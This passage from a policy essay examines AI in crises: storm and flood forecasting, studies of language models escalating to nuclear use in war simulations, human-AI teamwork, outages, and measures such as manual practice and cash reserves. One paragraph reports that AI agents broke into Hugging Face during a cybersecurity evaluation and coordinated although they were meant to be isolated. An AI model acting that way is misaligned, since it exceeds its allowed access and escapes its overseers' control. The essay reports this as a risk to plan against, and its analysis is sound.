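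Forecasters may also still be better at predicting when a storm will suddenly strengthen. Rapid intensification is a rise in wind speed of at least 56 km/h within a day. Between 2023 and 2025, forecasters caught more cases of it than the models they were compared with, and they scored best on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But Cangialosi and colleagues give no figure for DeepMind's model in these cases.

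One worry is that AI will fail in a storm unlike any on record. Physics models calculate how the atmosphere should move, whereas DeepMind's model finds patterns in historical data, as the former Hurricane Center official James Franklin explained to Michigan Public (2025). But DeepMind's model did well in 2025, an unusual season with three hurricanes in the strongest category. The main physics model kept predicting that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea, but the storm struck Jamaica. That model's five-day error for Melissa averaged more than 800 km, according to Gizmodo.

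AI has also improved flood forecasts for the many rivers that have no gauges to measure their flow, where floods are hard to predict. In 2024, Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI model predicted extreme floods on such rivers up to five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system identified them on the day. A village that never had a flood forecaster can benefit from such forecasts without losing any human skill. But accurate forecasts save lives only if warnings reach people and they act on them, and none of these studies measured whether that happened.

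### Language models in simulated wars

Responding to a crisis also requires deciding what to do, often without any record of similar cases. Researchers have tested AI's judgment in such situations mostly by putting language models in simulated military crises.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run simulations of eight imaginary nations over 14 days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

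*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is a rare comparison of AI with people. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a game simulating a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models played the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The newer models resembled the experts less, though this does not show that their choices were worse.

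Some of the differences were worrying. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon help with targeting. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when it was given the president's priorities. These included avoiding escalation, but protecting American lives came first, which may explain the result. The models' simulated discussions between team members had a "farcical harmony", whereas a real crisis team benefits from members who object. It made no significant difference whether the imaginary members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

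*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, the two sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the simulation randomly replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

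GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. Still, most emergencies have deadlines, and a model that seems restrained in a test without one might not be restrained in a real crisis.

These results do not show that people would have done better. Payne's study had no human players, and its games had winners and losers. In some scenarios, leaders were told that the opportunity might not come again. Human players who knew that nobody would die might also have used nuclear weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record includes only a few severe crises, and luck played a part in some of them.

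A larger test produced much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers on escalation recommended a nuclear threat or strike. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a strike most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

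Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include one. An adviser that seems safe in a single answer can therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. The rivalry and pressure to win in Payne's games probably explain the rest of the gap.

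The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A leader who asked only once would not see how much the answers can vary.

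This sensitivity can also be useful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's simulation with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and a nation that never responds to an invasion would also get a low score. Their method also depends on staff remembering to write careful instructions during a crisis.

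### People and AI deciding together

Most governments intend to keep people in charge of the most serious decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons. The protection this gives depends on how well people judge an AI's advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

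The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

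Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, deskilling does harm even while the AI is running. Doctors who lose their skill are a weaker fallback for their hospital if the AI fails, and they also become worse at catching its mistakes. They could go from improving on the AI's results, as the bird experts did, to making them worse, as the review readers did, even if the AI stayed the same.

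The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so a human check probably now lowers the average result on more tasks. But Caosun and Aral cite a newer field experiment at a management consultancy, by Dell'Acqua and others, in which workers who had learned to rely on an AI tool ended up worse off than those without access to it.

In a Copenhagen trial reported in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested an AI system that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On its own, the system caught 85% of cases, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without its alerts. The researchers showed dispatchers the alerts for a random half of the calls it flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests in flagged calls when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than one in five of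 the flagged calls were cardiac arrests, so dispatchers had good reason not to trust every alert.

Time pressure could also push people the other way, towards trusting AI too much. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review research from several fields and warn that people under pressure may accept an AI's decision without taking real control of it. In military settings, they describe a risk of "moral outsourcing", in which officers leave ethical responsibility to a system that seems objective. They do not measure how often this happens.

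### Why AI may fail when people need it

Even excellent AI is no help if a crisis disables it. Suppose a city's AI system works on 990 days out of 1,000, and crises occur on 20 of those 1,000 days. If the ten failures were spread at random, the system would almost always work in a crisis. But if five of them fell on crisis days, it would work in only 75% of crises, despite working on 99% of days overall. In the formula from the first section, p would be 0.75.

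A crisis can cause AI systems to fail because networks go down, everyone needs help at once and conditions are unfamiliar, as in the San Francisco blackout. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Such errors can build up during an emergency that lasts for days.

Enemies can also choose when to attack. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. A hostile state seeking to do the most harm might wait for a flood before attacking the system that directs the evacuation.

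Large outages already happen in calm times. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted British banks, the messaging app Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity. According to Amazon, two automated processes clashed and left a key database's internet address record empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers restored it by hand in under three hours. Further faults took about 12 more hours to clear. Most users could do little except wait or switch to another service.

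In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and went back to paper records, and some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand. These fallbacks worked partly because the tasks were simple enough for staff to do without practice. Pen and paper would not be enough to replace an AI that reads medical scans if doctors had stopped reading scans themselves.

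Both outages were also short, and neither happened during a disaster. They show that people can manage for a day or so without some of their computers, but they are weak evidence of how people would manage for a month without AI after an earthquake, when the engineers who would repair it might have no power or transport.

### When AI causes the crisis

AI can also start an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that many of the agents had communicated and worked together, although they were supposed to be isolated. The incident was far from a national emergency, but it was serious trouble that nobody had asked for.

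When AI causes a crisis, the organisation responding may not be able to trust its own AI. For example, if AI agents break into its systems and its assistant runs on the same model, the assistant may have the same faults. The responders would need a separate AI system, or people who could investigate without AI.

The formula also leaves out how often crises happen. Suppose a society has two crises per decade and loses 30 points in each, for a total of 60. If AI reduces the loss to 20 points per crisis but the number of crises rises to four, the total is 80, and the society is worse off even though it handles each crisis better. It would break even at three crises. AI could also prevent crises, for instance by finding software faults before attackers do, so it is hard to say whether the total will rise or fall.

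### Whether people would obey

A good decision also needs people to carry it out. If a city can be saved only by opening a floodgate that will flood nearby farms, the farmers may accept this from a mayor they can question, sue or vote out, but it is much less clear that they would accept it from an AI.

Surveys suggest people might not accept an AI's decisions in a crisis. In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. People objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel, and they minded less when the machine only gave advice. But participants were judging imaginary cases, and someone who objects to a machine's authority in a survey may still leave home when a phone warns of a flood.

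An AI system could make more accurate decisions than an official and still protect fewer people if residents are less willing to obey it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system picks the right streets to evacuate 95% of the time but only 60% of residents obey it. About 57% of the people in danger would leave. If an official is right 85% of the time and 80% of residents obey, 68% would leave.

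People accept some automatic decisions. Japan's high-speed trains brake automatically when sensors detect an earthquake, and passengers have no reason to want a say because there is no time for a person to decide, nobody has to sacrifice much, and engineers set the rule in advance. Automatic rules can also seem fairer than an official's choice. For example, if a relief fund pays out whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level, a minister cannot favour his home region.

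One compromise is for AI to recommend orders and an official to give them, which keeps someone accountable. But residents might stop obeying if they found out that the official signed whatever the system proposed.

### Where AI already does better

AI forecasts storm paths better than older methods do, and it predicts some floods that nobody could predict before. It is also better than unaided dispatchers at recognizing cardiac arrests, but it raises many false alarms. Premise 4 is therefore false for some important tasks. But human storm forecasters have kept their skills, so AI's benefit in that field does not show what would happen if people lost those skills.

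AI's record is strongest where people can check it often. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and forecasters could soon see how accurate each one was. The National Weather Service says the center also tested AI tools with its partners before using them for operational decisions. AI has no comparable record in deciding whether to threaten a rival or which district to flood. Such decisions are rare and differ from one another, and nobody can see afterwards what the alternative would have led to.

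No one knows whether AI outperforms human leaders in these decisions, and the simulations are reason enough not to assume that it does. A city could sensibly rely on AI to forecast a flood while keeping people who have practised deciding how to respond.

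## Ways to keep human capacity while using AI

People who decide how a city responds to a flood need practice, which takes time they could spend working with AI. If a society can keep its human capacity without giving up much of that time, delegating decisions to AI need not erode it. Some measures protect skills, and others protect a fallback, a variety of systems, or people's authority to decide. Hardly any of these measures are supported by evidence from a real crisis.

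### Regular work without automation

Airlines have tried for years to preserve pilots' skills while using automation. Pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain decides when this is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. This practice is cheap because the flight has to take place anyway.

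The FAA also warns that standard hand-flying exercises may not measure pilots' real skill, because pilots know them so well. It suggests less familiar tests, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic guidance or help from air traffic control.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires airlines to train pilots in some manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, but only recommends flying by hand on ordinary flights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives similar non-binding advice. According to a safety advisory from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, many pilots are reluctant or unable to practise. The advisory cites an industry survey whose 5,650 respondents broadly agreed that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, though this is opinion. Nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against fixed quotas,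 such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

Park and colleagues do give figures, but these come from their simulation, not from observing real workers. They set the AI's capability at 0.9, on a scale where 1 is full human skill, and made people do a fixed share of tasks without it:

| Share of tasks without AI | Human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
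| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises that a 20% rule, equivalent to one AI-free day a week, preserves 92% more skill than no rule. But people's skill still ends up well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Only the 40% rule gets skill above that threshold.

Park and colleagues also seem to underestimate the lost output. They put it at about 20% on AI-free days, or 4% of a week's output for one such day. But if output is proportional to skill, a person with a skill of 0.305 produces about a third as much as an AI at 0.9, so one AI-free day would reduce the week's output by about 13%. The model's learning and forgetting rates have weak support, so these results give reason to doubt that a little practice is enough, but they don't reliably show how much is needed.

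People can also use AI in ways that leave more of the thinking to them. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial caused no detectable harm to exam results, but teachers had to help set it up, and a student in a hurry can always open an ordinary chatbot. Professionals can do something similar without special software. Boudreaux told RAND about laying out ideas before asking a model anything, for fear of accepting whatever it produced. This takes only a few minutes, but it depends on self-discipline.

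### Relearning to navigate by the stars

In 2006, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the stars and other bodies in the sky (Arneson, 2015, *Charting a New Course*). By then the Navy relied on electronic systems such as GPS. The academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 because cyberattacks, electrical faults or satellite failures could leave a ship without GPS.

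The academy needed only three extra hours in an existing navigation course and a standard textbook to bring back celestial navigation. But three hours can only introduce the skill. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when an instructor asked a class of 20 who had ever found their position from the stars, one student half-heartedly raised her hand and another wavered. The academy's offshore sailing team got more serious practice in a race to Bermuda, when its members stopped using GPS once they were 50 miles from shore.

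A fallback can be useful without being as good as the technology it replaces. A skilled navigator can work out a position from the stars to within about 1.5 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). That is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog.

A rule alone may not maintain a skill. The US Coast Guard requires its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to measure the height of stars. But according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants get more attention during annual inventories than from the officers on watch. The rule might work better if inspectors asked an officer to find the ship's position with a sextant.

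### Switch-off exercises and reserves

An organisation can find out what its staff can still do without AI by switching it off for a shift. Such an exercise might have revealed the accounting firm's loss of knowledge before it gave up its software. EU rules already require financial firms to run similar tests, which must check their continuity plans against "severe but plausible scenarios" and include services from outside suppliers, according to Springlex (2024), a website that reproduces the regulations. The rules do not specifically require firms to switch off their AI.

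No study seems to have measured whether switch-off exercises improve the response to a real outage. The exercises also slow down work and could harm patients or customers. A hospital could reduce that risk by showing the AI's results only to a supervisor, who could step in if a doctor missed something dangerous.

Some fallbacks require reserves more than skill. Swedes rarely pay in cash, so a communications failure could leave them unable to buy food. On 1 July 2026, banks and shops expanded offline card payments for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel, according to *Offline card payments* (2026), a press release from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. The system is meant to cope with data outages of up to seven days, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. Customers need a physical card and a PIN. nocash.ro's *Sweden’s Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning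 for war outbreak* (2025) reports that Denmark and Norway had similar systems or would soon have them.

Card terminals still need electricity, so Sweden has also protected cash. A law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* has required most food shops and pharmacies to accept it at staffed checkouts since the same date. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* recommends that households keep about 1,000 kronor per adult and have cards from different networks. RTÉ reports that this much cash, about €93, should cover a week's essentials. At an interest rate of 2%, each adult who keeps it at home loses 20 kronor a year in interest. Shops and banks also have to pay for handling cash.

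The head of the Riksbank has urged people to keep cash and physical cards and to use them regularly, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. People who always pay by phone may forget their PINs. Paying in cash, though, takes almost no skill, so banknotes can still serve as a backup after years of disuse, whereas a doctor who has not read a scan for years is a much less reliable one.

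### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for over-reliance, override their output and stop them safely. *Article 26* requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

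Neither article explicitly requires those people to be able to do the work without the AI. A regulator might interpret "competence" that way, since a doctor who cannot read scans can hardly tell when to overrule an AI that does. But a hospital could probably comply with Article 14's stop requirement even if nobody there could read the scans once the AI was stopped.

These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

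The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to requiring a real fallback, but only for financial firms. It has applied since 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Firms that use outside computing services for critical or important functions must have tested exit plans, identify alternatives, and be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business (EUR-Lex). This presumably covers AI that a bank rents to decide on loans.

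DORA protects the service more than it protects human skill. A firm may move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, so it could comply by replacing one AI with another. Its contract must also provide for a transition period during which the old supplier keeps working. That helps when the firm ends the contract, but not when the supplier suddenly fails. Firms must have contingency measures for sudden failures, but the measures do not have to involve people.

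### Several suppliers

Before signing a contract, financial firms covered by DORA must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it or on closely connected companies. They have to weigh the costs and benefits of using several suppliers, but they don't have to use more than one.

A second AI supplier protects against an outage only if it does not depend on the same data centre as the first, and against errors only if its AI makes different mistakes. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a buyer should test how much they overlap. For example, a hospital could collect 200 scans that its main AI misread and give them to two possible backups. If one read 140 correctly (70%) and the other read 40 (20%), the first would be the better check on the main AI, even if the second was more accurate overall.

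Using several AI systems does not remove the need for human skill. A hospital that used two systems to read scans would have to pay for both, and for someone to resolve their disagreements. If one AI finds a tumour and the other does not, a doctor who can read the scan has to decide.

### Keeping people's authority

Skilled people also need the authority to act. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in important decisions in government, the military and critical infrastructure. For example, requiring at least three human members on a five-member emergency committee would keep people in the majority. But the committee might decide more slowly, and it might make worse decisions where the AI's judgment was better. The rule also would not stop an AI from narrowing the committee's options beforehand.

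Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping their expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. A city could test whether it could do this by having its staff plan a mock evacuation from start to finish without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests other checks, such as whether people still have effective decision rights and could replace the system.

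RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. But a low rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that people have stopped checking. An organisation could find out which by planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays. These proposals for protecting human authority are too new for anyone to know whether they work.

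### Who pays for practice

Organisations may not adopt these measures even when society would benefit. They pay for practice every year, while the benefit comes rarely and goes largely to other people.

Suppose a hospital has 20 doctors who usually read scans with AI, but each spends 80 hours a year reading them without it. They work half as fast unaided, so the hospital loses 800 hours of work, worth £80,000 at £100 an hour. Each year there is a 2% chance of a crisis that disables the AI for weeks. Practised doctors would then prevent £10 million of harm. Without them, £1 million of that harm would fall on the hospital through lawsuits and lost income, and the rest on patients and nearby hospitals.

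| | Cost per year | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital alone | £80,000 | £20,000 |
| Society, including the hospital | £80,000 | £200,000 |

The hospital loses £60,000 a year on average by paying for practice, although society gains £120,000. A manager who cancelled the practice and left after five years would have about a 90% chance of leaving before any such crisis. Each hospital might also cancel practice in the hope of sending its patients to a neighbour that had kept practising, and if they all did, no hospital would be ready.

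Practice is not always worth its cost, even to society as a whole. In this example, it would cost more than the harm it prevented if the chance of such a crisis were below 0.8% a year.

A health service could solve the incentive problem with a grant of just over £60,000 a year, or by requiring every hospital to practise. Frimpong proposes a protocol for withdrawing AI systems responsibly, and also expects organisations to adopt it only under certain conditions, such as enforcement through regulation or purchasing rules. In Sweden, no single shop or bank could make offline card payments work, so the Riksbank negotiated an agreement with card issuers, card networks and retailers, while parliament passed the law on accepting cash.

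### When practice costs lives

Keeping people involved in routine decisions can do harm where AI is more accurate. Suppose doctors find 90% of cancers with AI and 80% without it. If they read a fifth of all scans unaided to stay in practice, a hospital with 500 cancer patients a year would miss ten more cancers annually. The hospital would be accepting those missed cancers to prepare for an outage that might never happen.

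Driving is a similar case. If Waymo is right that its cars have 88% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, having people drive a fifth of its trips would lead to about two and a half times as many serious crashes as having the cars drive them all.

People can avoid much of this harm by practising on decisions that don't affect anyone. Doctors can read old scans with known answers, which also measures their skill, and pilots can use simulators. Doctors can also read each new scan before they see the AI's result, so every patient still gets the AI's help. These methods still take time, and people may try less hard when they know nobody is in danger or a machine will check their work.

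### Which skills to keep

Practice helps more where AI is more likely to fail in a crisis. In the first section's formula, if p is the chance that the AI works, each one-point improvement in the human fallback adds 1 − p points to the expected response. A 20-point improvement therefore adds 10 points if p is 0.5, but only 0.2 points if p is 0.99.

A skill also has a stronger claim to regular practice if people would need it before they could relearn it, and if nothing simpler could replace it. Some skills are necessary for only a few people. On these criteria, a society might make the following choices:

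| Task | When people would need it | Simpler substitute | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emergency scans | Within hours | None | Regular practice for doctors on call |
| Restarting a power grid | Within hours | None | A small team that drills often |
| Driving in an evacuation | Within a day | Walking, for short distances | A reserve of trained drivers |
| Buying food | Within days | Cash | Banknotes and shops that accept them |
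| Managing a firm's fixed assets | Within weeks | Spreadsheets | Written instructions |

The thinking in a task probably needs more practice than the physical routine. An FAA working group cites the simulator study of airline pilots as showing that mental skills, such as recognising failures, erode quickly without practice, although the study could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. A control room with one hour a month for training should therefore spend most of it practising how to work out what has gone wrong.
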